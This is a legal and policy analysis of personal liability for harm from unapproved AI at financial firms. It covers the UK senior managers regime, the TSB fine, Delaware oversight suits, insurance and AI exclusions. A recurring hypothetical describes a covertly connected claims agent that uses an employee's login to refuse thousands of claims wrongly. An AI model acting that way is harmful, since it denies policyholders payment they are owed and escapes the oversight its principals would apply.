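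Directors also bring in unapproved AI themselves. Star's non-executives said they could not have been expected to read all their board papers, which were long and often late. The judge rejected this because the board controls how much material it receives and when. He saw nothing wrong with directors using AI for help, but warned against their privately relying on summaries "unregulated by any agreed policy". A director who pastes confidential papers into a personal chatbot may leak them as well as get a poor summary.

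### How Britain's senior manager regime works

Section 174 applies to every British company. Financial firms are also subject to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), which Parliament created after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to show which executive had been responsible for what. It has covered banks since March 2016, insurers since December 2018 and most other financial firms since December 2019. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run the regime. The PRA oversees the safety of banks and insurers, and the FCA oversees how firms treat customers and markets.

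The regime lists senior management functions, such as chief executive, chief risk officer and head of compliance. A regulator must approve each person before they take up one of these jobs permanently. Another function, "other overall responsibility" (SMF18), covers an executive who runs an important area but holds none of these jobs.

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what they answer for. The regulators also prescribe certain responsibilities that a firm must assign to someone, including compliance with the outsourcing rules. At banks, insurers and the largest other firms, every activity must have a senior manager with overall responsibility for it, and a responsibilities map shows how these responsibilities fit together. The aim is to let the regulator look up who was in charge when something goes wrong.

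Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 also requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation. Other rules require them to delegate only to suitable people and to tell the regulator anything it would reasonably expect to know. More basic conduct rules, on matters such as integrity and due care, apply to most other staff. Members of the insurer's 40-person claims team could therefore face action for their own conduct, although none is a senior manager.

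Finally, Parliament added a duty of responsibility to the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. To punish someone for breaching it, the regulator must prove four things:

1. The person was a senior manager at the time.
2. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
3. The person was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach happened.
4. The person did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

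The 2013 Act that created the regime put the burden of proof on senior managers, presuming them guilty unless they could show that they had taken reasonable steps. The government dropped this presumption before it took effect, partly because of doubts about its fairness. Managers still collect evidence as if they had to prove their innocence, since a regulator will ask for it and a missing record is hard to explain.

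The regulators' guidance on reasonable steps covers what the manager knew or should have known, whether they delegated sensibly and followed up, and how they responded to warnings. The regulators say they will not judge with hindsight. Unlike a shareholder suing in Delaware, they do not need to prove bad faith or that anybody lost money. They can ban managers and impose unlimited fines.

### Enforcement and the fine on TSB's technology chief

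Few senior managers have faced published sanctions, and most of the prominent cases concern the manager's own honesty or judgment. In 2018 the FCA and PRA fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The FCA later banned him for misleading it about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. An April issue of Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) describes two more recent actions, which concerned a failure to be open with the PRA and an alleged lack of integrity. Neither regulator appears to have punished anyone under the duty of responsibility.

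The case closest to unapproved AI is the PRA's 2023 fine on Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, for failing to take "reasonable steps" (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2023). Stephenson Harwood's *First SMCR enforcement decision for failure to take "reasonable steps"* describes it as the first of its kind.

TSB had separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds' computers. Sabadell, the Spanish bank that bought TSB, wanted to move it to a version of Sabadell's own system. Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, together called SABIS, would build and run the new platform, and SABIS hired other suppliers. Abarca knew SABIS well because he had been chief executive of its Spanish arm before joining TSB in October 2015. His statement of responsibilities covered the migration. He shared responsibility for TSB's outsourcing rules with another senior manager,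 and he was responsible for the SABIS relationship.

The main migration was due in November 2017 but slipped to April 2018. Some services had moved by then, and each had run into problems. Abarca did not make TSB formally reassess whether SABIS could cope. On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform was ready, although some tests were unfinished. It referred to confirmations from its own suppliers, some of which it had not yet received and which carried caveats. In a memo recommending the migration, Abarca wrote one paragraph saying he was satisfied TSB could rely on SABIS's letter, which the board never saw.

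TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data transferred correctly, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and so did technology in all 550 branches. According to the Bank of England, TSB did not return to normal until December. The bank paid £32.7 million in redress, and the two regulators fined it £48.65 million. The PRA fined Abarca £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled, which was about 0.17% of the bank's fine.

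The PRA faulted Abarca for treating SABIS's letter as a report of what SABIS had found, when parts of it stated only what SABIS expected, and for never checking whether SABIS had tested what its suppliers told it. It did not accuse him of writing the faulty software or of knowing that it would fail, and it accepted that he had believed nobody would migrate until the platform was ready. The contracts met the outsourcing rules and SABIS belonged to the same group, but neither fact excused him.

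When a vendor switches on an AI feature, a manager who relies on its assurance that the feature is safe, without asking what the vendor tested, repeats Abarca's mistake. The comparison is weaker for an agent that a claims team connected in secret. Abarca knew about the migration, owned the risk on the bank's register and had years to ask questions, whereas the claims team's manager may never have heard of the agent. Abarca also settled, so no tribunal has tested the PRA's reasoning.

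### Similar regimes elsewhere

Australia, Ireland, Hong Kong and Singapore have borrowed the idea of naming responsible managers. The European Union instead places its duties on the whole management body, which is roughly the board and, in some countries, the top executives. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers technology risk at financial firms, and the NIS2 directive covers cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, transport and health. EU countries put NIS2 into effect through their own laws.

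| Regime | Started | Who answers | What they must do | Consequences for the individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, SM&CR | 2016 for banks, 2018 for insurers | A named manager for each activity | Take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area | Fine, ban, public censure |
| Australia, Financial Accountability Regime | 2024 for banks, 2025 for insurers and pension funds | Named "accountable persons" | Act with care and take reasonable steps to prevent material breaches of financial law | Disqualification, loss of deferred pay |
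| Ireland, Senior Executive Accountability Regime | 2024, and 2025 for non-executives | Holders of named senior roles | Take reasonable steps to avoid breaches in their area | Fine, disqualification |
| Hong Kong, managers-in-charge | 2017 for securities firms | A manager for each of eight core functions | Meet the existing duties of senior management | Fine, ban |
| Singapore, individual accountability guidelines | 2021 | Senior managers whom the firm identifies | Answer for the staff and business in their charge | No direct penalty for breaching the guidelines |
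| EU, DORA | January 2025 | The whole management body | Approve and oversee how the firm manages technology risk | Depends on national law |
| EU, NIS2 | Laws due by October 2024 | The whole management body | Approve and oversee cybersecurity measures, and take training | Liability under national law, and in some cases a temporary ban |

Naming an executive for each function makes it easier to assign responsibility for unapproved AI. The Australian and Hong Kong regimes each expect one executive to answer for information technology, so a regulator investigating an AI agent that management did not know about can start with that person. Australia's regime also makes managers who share a responsibility jointly accountable, so they cannot shift the blame to one another. Ireland's central bank can pursue individuals for their own failings without first establishing that the firm broke the law.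 Singapore relies on softer pressure, although in November 2025 its financial regulator proposed guidelines that would hold boards and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risk.

DORA requires financial firms to keep an inventory of the technology that supports their business and a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. An employee who accepts a chatbot's terms of service and uses it for work may have added a supplier that appears in neither. The management body has ultimate responsibility for technology risk, and its members must keep their knowledge of the subject up to date, so they could not easily plead ignorance of AI. This duty is collective, however, so a regulator may find it harder to show which member should have noticed the gap.

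### Which manager answers when nobody was assigned AI

If an AI system unfairly rejects claims at a UK insurer, a senior manager can be held responsible even if the insurer's documents never mention AI. The duty of responsibility attaches to the activity in which the breach happened, here claims handling. FCA rules require insurers to handle claims fairly and not to reject them unreasonably, whether a person or a program makes the decision. The senior manager responsible for claims is therefore the obvious first target for enforcement. Regulators also look at who ran the activity in practice, so an omission from a statement of responsibilities does not excuse the person who was in charge.

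Other managers could answer for their own part. At the insurer, the managers with something to explain might be these:

| Senior manager | Link to the harm | Steps that would probably have been reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Head of claims | The unlawful refusals happened in their department | Compare refusal rates between teams each month, recheck a sample, and require written approval before software decides a claim |
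| Head of operations and technology | The agent used an employee's login to the claims system | Limit how many claims one account can refuse, and investigate accounts that work faster than a person can |
| Head of compliance | The staff tip arrived in month 4 | Check the tip within days, tell the board committee and consider telling the FCA |
| Chief executive | They decide how to divide responsibilities among senior managers | Check that every activity has an owner, including software that teams connect themselves |

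The head of claims would be in the weakest position, because the water-damage team's refusal rate jumped from 8% to 28% in the agent's first month, and asking about that jump required no knowledge of AI. If the head of claims had checked the team's figures at the end of the first month and stopped the agent by the end of the second, 4,000 policyholders would have received a wrongful refusal instead of 14,000.

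Their best defence would be that the team hid the agent. But Leeson also hid his losses, and the court still expected his superiors to ask about results they could not explain. A head of claims who had banned unapproved software, checked refusal rates every month and recalculated a sample would have a good defence even if all three measures had failed, because the duty is only to take reasonable steps. The head of technology would have a stronger case, because software that uses a genuine login looks much like an employee working, and a regulator would have to show that limits on individual accounts were normal practice at similar firms.

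The tip in month 4 affects the liability of the head of compliance and the head of claims in Britain, as it did under Delaware law, but the threshold is lower. An officer could be fined for carelessly misreading the tip, whereas in Delaware the question was whether the officer had understood it and kept quiet. Regulators could also act before the directors received the regulator's letter in month 5, because the insurer had already been breaking the rules for months.

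Non-executive directors would be less exposed to personal liability. The regime treats the chairs of the board and its main committees as senior managers, but the FCA and PRA expect them to supervise, not to run departments. The chair of the committee responsible for claims would need to show that it received sensible figures and asked about them.

### Parliament, the regulators and reform

Britain has no AI-specific rules for financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) says its existing rules, including the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), already apply to AI. Parliament's Treasury Committee opened an inquiry in February 2025 and reported on 20 January 2026 that relying on existing rules was not enough. In non-binding recommendations, it asked the FCA to explain, by the end of 2026, how much senior managers need to understand the AI systems they oversee (Insurance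 Journal, *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say*, 2026). It also asked for guidance on their accountability for harm that AI causes (HFW, *AI in financial services*).

In July 2026 the FCA published a review of AI in retail finance led by Sheldon Mills. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* notes that the review leaves the senior managers regime unchanged, with clarification to follow on AI that acts autonomously. On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice. Governance and accountability is one of its three main subjects, according to a law firm's summary in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The law firm expects supervisors to look harder at how firms use AI. Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) reports that the FCA had found weak oversight and unclear accountability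 at firms.

David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said that the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, November 2026). The CFA Institute, a body for investment professionals, supports the idea of relying on existing rules but asked the FCA to define "reasonable steps" and "meaningful oversight" for AI in important services to consumers (Brusnahan, *CFA Institute calls for greater clarity from FCA's AI approach*).

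On 24 November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out the regulator's expectations for companies that want to develop or deploy AI agents. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported to financial advisers that regulatory obligations stay with the firm and its senior managers. That principle also covers an agent nobody approved, since an insurer owes its duties to policyholders whether or not it chose to deploy the agent.

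Until a tribunal rules on an AI case, the TSB notice is probably the best guide to how much a manager has to understand. The PRA expected Abarca to distinguish test results from hopes that the system would work, and to challenge the supplier when earlier work had gone badly, but not to inspect code. By that standard, a manager responsible for AI would need to know what a system decides, what evidence shows that it works, who checked that evidence and what happens when the system fails. They would not need to explain how the model produces an answer.

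In July 2025 the Treasury said it wanted to halve the regime's administrative burden, and the first changes took effect on 24 April 2026. Under the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026), firms have 12 weeks to apply for approval of a temporary replacement, who can then stay in the role until the regulator decides. Previously, firms had to obtain the approval within 12 weeks. The FCA also added guidance on SMF18 and on when two managers may split a prescribed responsibility. According to the July issue of Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), a bill before Parliament would remove the legal requirement for statements of responsibilities and let regulators accept a notification instead of approving some appointments in advance. The law firm suggests that SMF18 could move to notification because it has become something of a catch-all.

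The regulators could still require statements of responsibilities under their own rules, and probably will in some form. Without those statements, the regime would lose much of its usefulness for unapproved AI. Many firms would also place an executive responsible for AI under SMF18, so lighter checks there would reduce scrutiny of the people appointed to deal with a new risk.

### Whether one manager should answer for AI

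In a 2022 discussion paper, British regulators asked whether to create a dedicated senior management function or prescribed responsibility for AI. Most firms that replied thought the existing structure was enough. The regulators have created neither, and the Mills Review left the regime unchanged.

The argument for a dedicated role is strongest where no existing manager is naturally responsible for the AI. No department is in charge of unapproved AI, so nobody has a budget to search for it. The head of claims may assume that the technology team is looking, while the technology team waits for departments to register what they use. A named person would have to ensure the search happened, and the regulator would know whom to ask about it. As a partial precedent, the PRA has since 2024 expected banks that calculate their own capital requirements to name a senior manager for their overall framework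 for controlling the risk from mathematical models.

One problem with making a single senior manager responsible for AI is that it is spreading into every part of a financial firm. Grant Thornton's *Mills Review* argues that most if not all senior managers will have some responsibility for overseeing AI, and that their statements of responsibilities should spell this out. A single AI manager could not know whether a refusal was fair, a loan sensible or a trade lawful. Worse, the people who do know might leave those questions to the AI manager, who would then take the blame for departments they did not control. It is also unclear what counts as AI, since an update could replace a fixed rule in claims software with a language model.

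The two positions are easier to reconcile if the AI manager is responsible for finding AI and each department head is responsible for what it does in their department. The AI manager would run the searches, keep the inventory, make sure new high-risk uses reached the right committee, and have the authority to shut one down while somebody checked it. The head of claims would still be responsible for every refusal. This division would not have excused either of them at the insurer. The AI manager would have had to explain why nobody examined accounts that refused claims faster than a person could, and the head of claims would have had to explain why nobody asked about a refusal rate of 28%.

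A separate post would cost a small firm more than it is worth, so the chief executive or head of operations could take on the inventory. A large firm can write the responsibility into an existing senior manager's statement now, without waiting for the regulator. It should state in the same document that the other senior managers remain responsible for AI in their own areas. Otherwise it risks a failure like the one at TSB, where two managers shared responsibility for the outsourcing rules and still no one challenged the supplier's assurance.

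## Who can sue, how often they win and who pays

No regulator enforces Delaware's duty of oversight, so a director who breaches it pays nothing unless someone with the right to sue persuades a judge to hear the claim and then collects a settlement or judgment. In Britain and Australia, regulators can bring cases against careless managers.

### Who can bring the claim

The claim belongs to the company, and its board normally decides whether to pursue it. At the hypothetical insurer, neither the policyholders whose claims the agent refused nor the state regulator can bring it. A shareholder can sue on the company's behalf, but must have owned shares during the failure and must keep them until the suit ends, so an investor who bought in after the refusals became public cannot sue.

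Pension funds are typical plaintiffs. The Birmingham Retirement and Relief System was a lead plaintiff in the suit over Facebook's handling of user data, according to *Case Study*, an account by the fund's lawyers, Scott+Scott. The suit recovered $190 million for Meta, Facebook's parent company, which would have raised the value of a 0.1% stake by at most $190,000. The lawyers have far more at stake, because the court awards them part of what the company recovers and they usually bear the cost if the case fails, so in practice law firms largely decide which failures of oversight reach a court.

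Shareholders file many cases. *Shareholder Litigation in Delaware*, by Cox, Thomas and Bai, covers all 4,741 complaints about breaches of directors' and officers' duties filed in the Delaware Court of Chancery from 2004 to 2019. Removing duplicates leaves 2,958, or about 185 a year, and most had nothing to do with oversight. But Shapira writes in *Special Litigation Committees in Caremark Cases* that an oversight suit now follows virtually every corporate fiasco.

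A board can also regain control of a shareholder's suit by appointing a special litigation committee of independent directors to investigate it. If the committee wants to drop the case, the judge checks its independence and its reasoning, and may still refuse. Myers, in *The Decisions of the Corporate Special Litigation Committees*, found that most of the claims these committees handled ended in settlement, despite their reputation for getting claims dismissed. Blue Bell's committee sided with the shareholder.

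If the company goes bankrupt, whoever manages the bankruptcy controls the claim. *Rare Del. Oversight Ruling Sends Governance Wake-Up Call* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2025) describes the Teligent case as a rare example of such a person suing directors for oversight failures.

A company can also change which state's rules apply by moving its registration. Texas presumes by statute that directors act in good faith, and a plaintiff there has to show fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law, according to Bloomberg Law. Since 2025 Texas has also let listed companies refuse derivative suits from anyone who holds less than a minimum share of the stock, which the company can set as high as 3%. In a company worth $10 billion, that minimum could be $300 million.

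### Asking for the company's records

Before filing an oversight claim, a shareholder needs specific facts about what the directors knew, whereas plaintiffs in most American lawsuits can file first and get the other side's documents later. Shareholders usually get these facts through Section 220 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which lets them inspect company records for a proper purpose. Investigating wrongdoing qualifies if there is some credible basis for suspecting it. The insurer's $60 million in refunds and penalties would be more than enough.

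Until 2025, courts sometimes ordered companies to hand over directors' emails when the formal records left gaps. In March of that year, the Delaware legislature narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. Bloomberg Law describes the change as a direct response to the growing number of oversight claims and to some well-known companies leaving the state. A shareholder can now generally see only a fixed list of documents, including board and committee minutes, materials that directors received in connection with actions they took, and directors' independence questionnaires. The request must describe its purpose and the records it seeks with reasonable particularity. To get anything else, the shareholder must show a compelling need and provide clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is essential.

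The change weakens claims that a board had no reporting system less than it weakens other claims, because they depend on what is missing from the minutes, which are still available. If a company kept no minutes, the court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

Claims that directors ignored a warning are harder to build now. The tip to the insurer's ethics line never reached a director, so it would not appear in board papers and a shareholder would probably never learn of it. The regulator's letter did reach the directors, but the insurer could argue that because they did nothing about it, the letter was not connected with any action they took and so falls outside the list of records a shareholder can inspect. That would be perverse, because it would hide the evidence in the cases where directors behaved worst, and a judge might well reject the argument.

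### Getting past the board

The claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder must either ask the board to sue or explain why asking would be futile. Nearly all plaintiffs argue futility, because the board can refuse a request to sue and the business judgment rule then protects the refusal.

The Delaware Supreme Court set out the current test in 2021, in an earlier suit against Facebook's directors. For each member of the board at the time of the suit, the judge asks whether the director

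1. received a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct,
2. faces a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims, or
3. lacks independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability.

Asking the board to sue is futile if the answer to any of these questions is yes for at least half of the directors. A director whom the exculpation clause protects from paying for carelessness does not face a substantial likelihood of liability for it, so the shareholder has to allege bad faith at the start of the case.

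Suppose the insurer has ten directors, and only the three on the claims committee saw the regulator's letter. Even if those three ignored it in bad faith, the other seven could decide impartially whether to sue them, so the judge would dismiss the shareholder's suit. The suit could survive if at least two of the seven depended on any of the three. It would also have a good chance of surviving if the letter went to all ten. Replacing directors between the failure and the suit also changes the number of impartial directors, though a board that did this only to defeat a claim would invite suspicion.

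The same test protects officers. The insurer's head of claims has no exculpation in a derivative suit and was probably grossly negligent in not asking about a refusal rate of 28%. But if most of the directors are blameless, they control the claim against the head of claims and may decide not to pursue it. Bloomberg Law recounts that the suit over harassment at McDonald's, which established that officers owe a duty of oversight, was dismissed because the board had tried to deal with the problem. The legal threshold is therefore lower for officers than for directors, but officers are not necessarily easier to sue. A new owner or a bankruptcy trustee would not share the board's reluctance to sue them.

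### How often claims survive

Between 1996 and 2019, almost no oversight claim survived a motion to dismiss, according to Legal Dive. The best-known count of later outcomes is in *Three Lessons From Three Years of Post-'Marchand' Caselaw* (2022), for which Stuhlmiller and Mammarella, lawyers at a Delaware firm, examined the 21 published trial court rulings that followed the Blue Bell decision of June 2019.

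| Period | Rulings | Claims that survived | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 to August 2020 | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| The following two years or so | 12 | 1 | 8% |
| Both together | 21 | 5 | 24% |

The numbers are too small to show that courts became more receptive to these cases and then less so. If a case's true chance of survival had been the same throughout, luck would still produce a drop at least this large about 8% of the time. Stuhlmiller and Mammarella also point out that boards may have improved their procedures after 2019, which would leave fewer good cases to bring.

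All five surviving claims involved some breach of regulation. They concerned drug trials, an oil pipeline leak, misstated accounts, contaminated cancer drugs and aircraft safety. In more recent rulings, claims over Teligent and over sexual assaults by agents of eXp World Holdings, an estate agency, survived, while those over Walgreens, Segway, B. Riley and Boeing's door plug failed.

In *Oversizing Caremark*, Shiman (2025) reviewed every Delaware oversight decision since 1996 and concluded that the celebrated expansion of the duty is more rhetorical than real. In his account, directors have changed how they run their boards because they believe the law has become stricter, but courts rarely hold them liable. In a related article on decisions up to 2024, Shiman found that judges let claims proceed more than twice as often when the misconduct caused people severe physical or mental harm as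 when it only cost investors money. Judges from both political parties ruled much alike. Weinstein and colleagues similarly observe that the claims allowed to proceed in recent years usually followed a loss of life or health.

This pattern may not reflect judges' response to suffering itself, because companies whose products can kill people tend to have clear safety rules and an obvious central risk, both of which make bad faith easier to infer. Under either explanation, an unapproved AI agent that wrongly refuses urgent cancer treatment would put directors at considerably greater risk than one that causes hardship by wrongly refusing to pay for water damage, even if the two made the same number of mistakes.

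Survival rates cover only published rulings. They leave out shareholders who inspect the records, find nothing and never sue, as well as suits that settle before a judge rules. The chance that a given scandal leads to a surviving claim is probably below the 24% in the table.

### Settlements and trials

Once a court lets a claim proceed, the company has to produce documents and the directors have to testify. Scott+Scott's suit against Meta took more than seven years and 37 depositions (sworn questioning before trial), and the defendants produced over 9 million pages. The court also sanctioned Sheryl Sandberg, the former chief operating officer, for destroying emails.

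Few cases reach a judgment. Hamermesh and Wachter (2021) counted only five shareholder suits of any kind over public companies that the Court of Chancery decided after a trial between 2011 and 2015. As of July 2025, no shareholder had ever won by arguing that a board had completely failed to oversee the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025).

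Meta's shareholders alleged that the company's leaders had ignored warnings about Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained Facebook users' data, and had then used the company's money to pay a $5 billion fine. They wanted Mark Zuckerberg and the other defendants to reimburse $8 billion personally, according to DLA Piper (2025). The trial opened on 16 July 2025, and the parties settled at the start of its second day, a few days before Zuckerberg was due to testify. The court approved the $190 million settlement in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). Meta also agreed to change its whistleblower programme, its standards for independent directors and its insider trading policies.

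The $190 million settlement is about 2.4% of the $8 billion the shareholders asked for, but they would have received the full amount only if they had won on everything. Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Bloomberg Law that she expected a settlement this late to reflect more closely than usual what the parties thought they could prove.

Boeing's directors settled the suit over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million in 2021, and their insurers paid it. A suit over suspicious opioid shipments by the drug distributor Cencora ended in a payment of $111 million, according to Bloomberg Law. The law firm Scott+Scott does not say who paid for Meta's settlement.

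Blue Bell is the exception, since its leaders went through a full trial and are waiting for the result. A 2020 settlement resolved a related lawsuit, and in December 2025 the judge held that it had no effect on the claims the shareholder was still pursuing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims in Delaware* (2025). Lawyers sometimes describe the Blue Bell case itself as settled. Irvin and colleagues, for example, write that the parties settled for $60 million in 2020.

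### Indemnification and insurance

A Delaware company can pay its directors' legal bills as they come in, provided the directors promise to repay the money if they turn out not to be entitled to it. This is the most important protection for most directors, because most cases end before anyone owes anything beyond legal bills.

In a derivative suit, Delaware law allows the company to cover directors' expenses but not a settlement or judgment. The company receives that money, so reimbursing the directors would hand it back to them. Deeken (2024), in *Blue Bell Meltdown Serves Up a Double Dip of Danger for Directors*, notes that someone whom a court has found liable for disloyalty will have trouble showing the good faith that indemnification requires.

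Delaware lets a company buy insurance for its directors even against losses that it could not reimburse itself. The part of a policy known as Side A pays directors directly when the company cannot, and it usually pays for derivative settlements.

The terms of directors' liability insurance explain much about why cases settle. Policies generally exclude deliberate fraud and crime, and Deeken warns that some also exclude disloyalty or bad faith. But Irvin and colleagues point out that the fraud exclusion often applies only after a final judgment or an admission. A director who settles without admitting anything therefore keeps the cover, while one who loses at trial may be found to have acted in bad faith and lose it. The shareholders' lawyers also have reason to settle to preserve the cover, since the policy may be worth more than the directors' personal assets.

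Blue Bell's leaders tried to claim under general liability policies, which cover a company for accidents that injure people or damage property. A federal appeals court ruled for the insurers in 2023. It accepted that the directors and officers were insured while managing the business, but it did not consider a deliberate breach of duty an accident. The shareholder was also claiming for financial loss, not for anyone's illness. Deeken advises having an insurance lawyer read the policy before joining a board.

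Even if no one disputes its wording, an insurance policy can run out, because all the defendants share one limit and their legal fees usually reduce it. Many policies also exclude claims by the company against its own directors, except derivative suits by shareholders, so a suit that the board itself pursues might not be covered.

Despite these gaps, outside (non-executive) directors hardly ever pay out of their own pockets. *Outside Director Liability* (2006), the standard study, by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, found only 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies had personally paid damages, settlements or legal costs. Two of these cases arose from the accounting scandals at Enron, where ten outside directors paid $13 million between them, and WorldCom, where twelve paid $24.75 million. Both companies were insolvent, and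 their insurance was too small to cover the claims. The study is now twenty years old and covers only outside directors, but the structure it describes has barely changed.

British regulators do not let financial firms pay regulatory fines for their managers or insure them against those fines, so TSB could not have paid Abarca's £81,620 fine. A British senior manager is much less likely to face a claim worth hundreds of millions, but more likely to pay any penalty personally.

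### Policies that exclude AI

When Irvin and colleagues wrote about directors and AI, insurers had no standard exclusion for AI. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted one for several types of liability policy, including directors' and officers' insurance. It removes cover for claims arising from anyone's actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI, such as claims over inadequate AI policies or training. From January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers adopt, offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

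Berkley's exclusion applies whether or not management approved the AI. Under a policy that includes it, the insurer's directors could have no cover for a suit over the claims agent, even though they had never heard of the agent. They could argue that the suit is about unlawful claims handling and that the software was incidental. Although that is the stronger argument about the duty of oversight, it may be less persuasive in a coverage dispute, because American courts tend to read phrases like "arising from" broadly.

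The exclusions may not spread quickly. The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability insurance, reported in mid-2026 that buyers had plenty of insurers to choose from, which made it hard for any insurer to impose restrictive terms. The blog expects insurers to try again when competition eases. Insurers worry about "silent AI", meaning AI losses that fall under policies written without those losses in mind.

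Irvin and colleagues also suggest adding a sentence to indemnity agreements to protect directors who rely in good faith on information from officers, even if AI produced some of it. This sensible addition would help a director who relied on a report that an employee had drafted with an unapproved chatbot, but not one who failed to ask for a report.

### The first AI derivative suits

In 2026 shareholders began suing boards over AI. On 24 April an Adobe shareholder sued Shantanu Narayen, who had recently stepped down as chief executive, and 13 other current and former directors and officers, according to The D&O Diary. The shareholder alleges that Adobe trained its small language models on Books3, a collection of pirated books, and that executives preferred asking for forgiveness to asking for approval. The company now faces several copyright suits.

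A Microsoft shareholder filed a similar complaint against 14 directors and officers on 30 June, alleging that they allowed copyright infringement and concealed problems with Copilot, the company's AI assistant. A third suit accuses Alphabet's board of ignoring red flags about the use of creative works, images and voiceprints to train Google's models, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*.

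These suits are a poor guide to liability for unapproved AI. They concern how companies build AI and what they tell investors about it, and the shareholders allege that the companies' leaders knew what was happening. The Microsoft complaint alleges that the board received regular reports and approved the key decisions. That is closer to a Massey claim, in which directors knowingly let the company break the law, than to a claim that directors failed to find out. Microsoft is also incorporated in Washington State, so Delaware law does not govern its directors' duties.

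All three suits are at an early stage in federal courts on the West Coast, and no court appears to have ruled on whether any of them may proceed. They show how a claim over unapproved AI would probably arise. The people harmed first sue the company, and then a shareholder files a second suit blaming the board for the first.

### What a director can expect to pay

The pieces above allow a rough estimate for one outside director of the insurer, once its $60 million loss is public. The inputs are assumptions. Say there is a 30% chance of a suit naming the director, a 10% chance that such a suit survives the motion to dismiss, and a 2% chance that a director in a surviving suit pays anything personally, and that the payment would be $5 million:

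0.30 × 0.10 × 0.02 × $5,000,000 = $3,000

The 10% is between the 8% and 24% in Stuhlmiller and Mammarella's count, and closer to 8% because that count leaves out claims that shareholders abandoned. The 2% is a guess consistent with 13 cases in 25 years. The $5 million is deliberately higher than what outside directors paid at Enron and WorldCom, which was about $1.3 million and $2.1 million each.

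The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Situation | Sued | Suit survives | Pays personally | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 30% | 10% | 2% | $3,000 |
| The board read the regulator's letter and did nothing | 60% | 50% | 2% | $30,000 |
| An AI exclusion removes the insurance | 30% | 10% | 50% | $75,000 |
| Both | 60% | 50% | 50% | $750,000 |

Ignoring a clear warning multiplies the expected payment by ten, and losing the insurance multiplies it by twenty-five. A director who can check only one document on joining the board should probably read the insurance policy. These figures assume that the loss has already happened. If the chance of such a loss in a given year were 1%, the director's expected payment in the starting case would be $30 a year, for a job that might pay $300,000 at a large public company.

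The estimate covers only damages and settlements. A director in a suit that fails early might still spend 40 hours with lawyers, and one in a suit that survives might spend 400. Valuing that time at $500 an hour gives

0.30 × (0.90 × 40 + 0.10 × 400) × $500 = $11,400

which is nearly four times the expected payment. If a surviving suit also had a one in four chance of costing the director another board seat worth $300,000 a year for four years, that would add $9,000. Other costs are harder to price. The director's emails may be read out in court, other boards will ask about the suit before making an offer, and newspapers will report the allegations whether or not anyone ever proves them. An officer could lose a job and unpaid bonuses as well.

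An average also shows little about how the risk is distributed. Under the starting assumptions, of every 10,000 directors in this position, 9,994 would pay nothing and six would pay $5 million each, enough to bankrupt many board members.

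## Whether personal liability changes what managers do

An outside director of the hypothetical insurer can expect to pay about $3,000 once the $60 million loss is public, which is unlikely to change how a board works. But directors and officers also fear legal proceedings, bad publicity, losing their jobs and, in some countries, prison. Lawmakers who impose personal liability rely on that fear to make managers careful. Economists have worked out when it should do so, and researchers have studied several legal changes that increased or reduced managers' exposure to liability.

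### When punishing a person adds something

A company that has to pay for all the harm its staff cause already has good reason to make its managers careful, and it can do so through pay, promotion and dismissal. Punishing the manager as well might therefore add nothing. Reinier Kraakman's 1998 survey of the theory, which FindLaw reproduces, reports broad agreement on this point. If company and employee can both afford the damages and can bargain easily with each other, it matters little which of them is liable. Company liability becomes more useful as the harm exceeds what the employee could pay.

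Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, looked for cases where company liability is not enough. The worst a company can normally do to an employee is dismiss them, which may not matter much to someone who could easily find another job. The state can impose heavier penalties, including prison.

The insurer's head of claims could be in this position. Suppose that comparing refusal rates between teams every month would lower the yearly chance of a $60 million loss from 2% to 1%. The check is then worth $600,000 a year to the company. If dismissal would cost the head of claims $200,000 in lost earnings, the check is worth $2,000 a year to them. If it also slows the department down and cuts their bonus by $10,000 a year, they will skip it. The total personal penalty would have to reach $1 million to change their mind. Dismissal accounts for $200,000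 of that, leaving $800,000 for the state to impose. If the state punished only one careless manager in ten, its penalty would have to be $8 million, which is more than most managers own.

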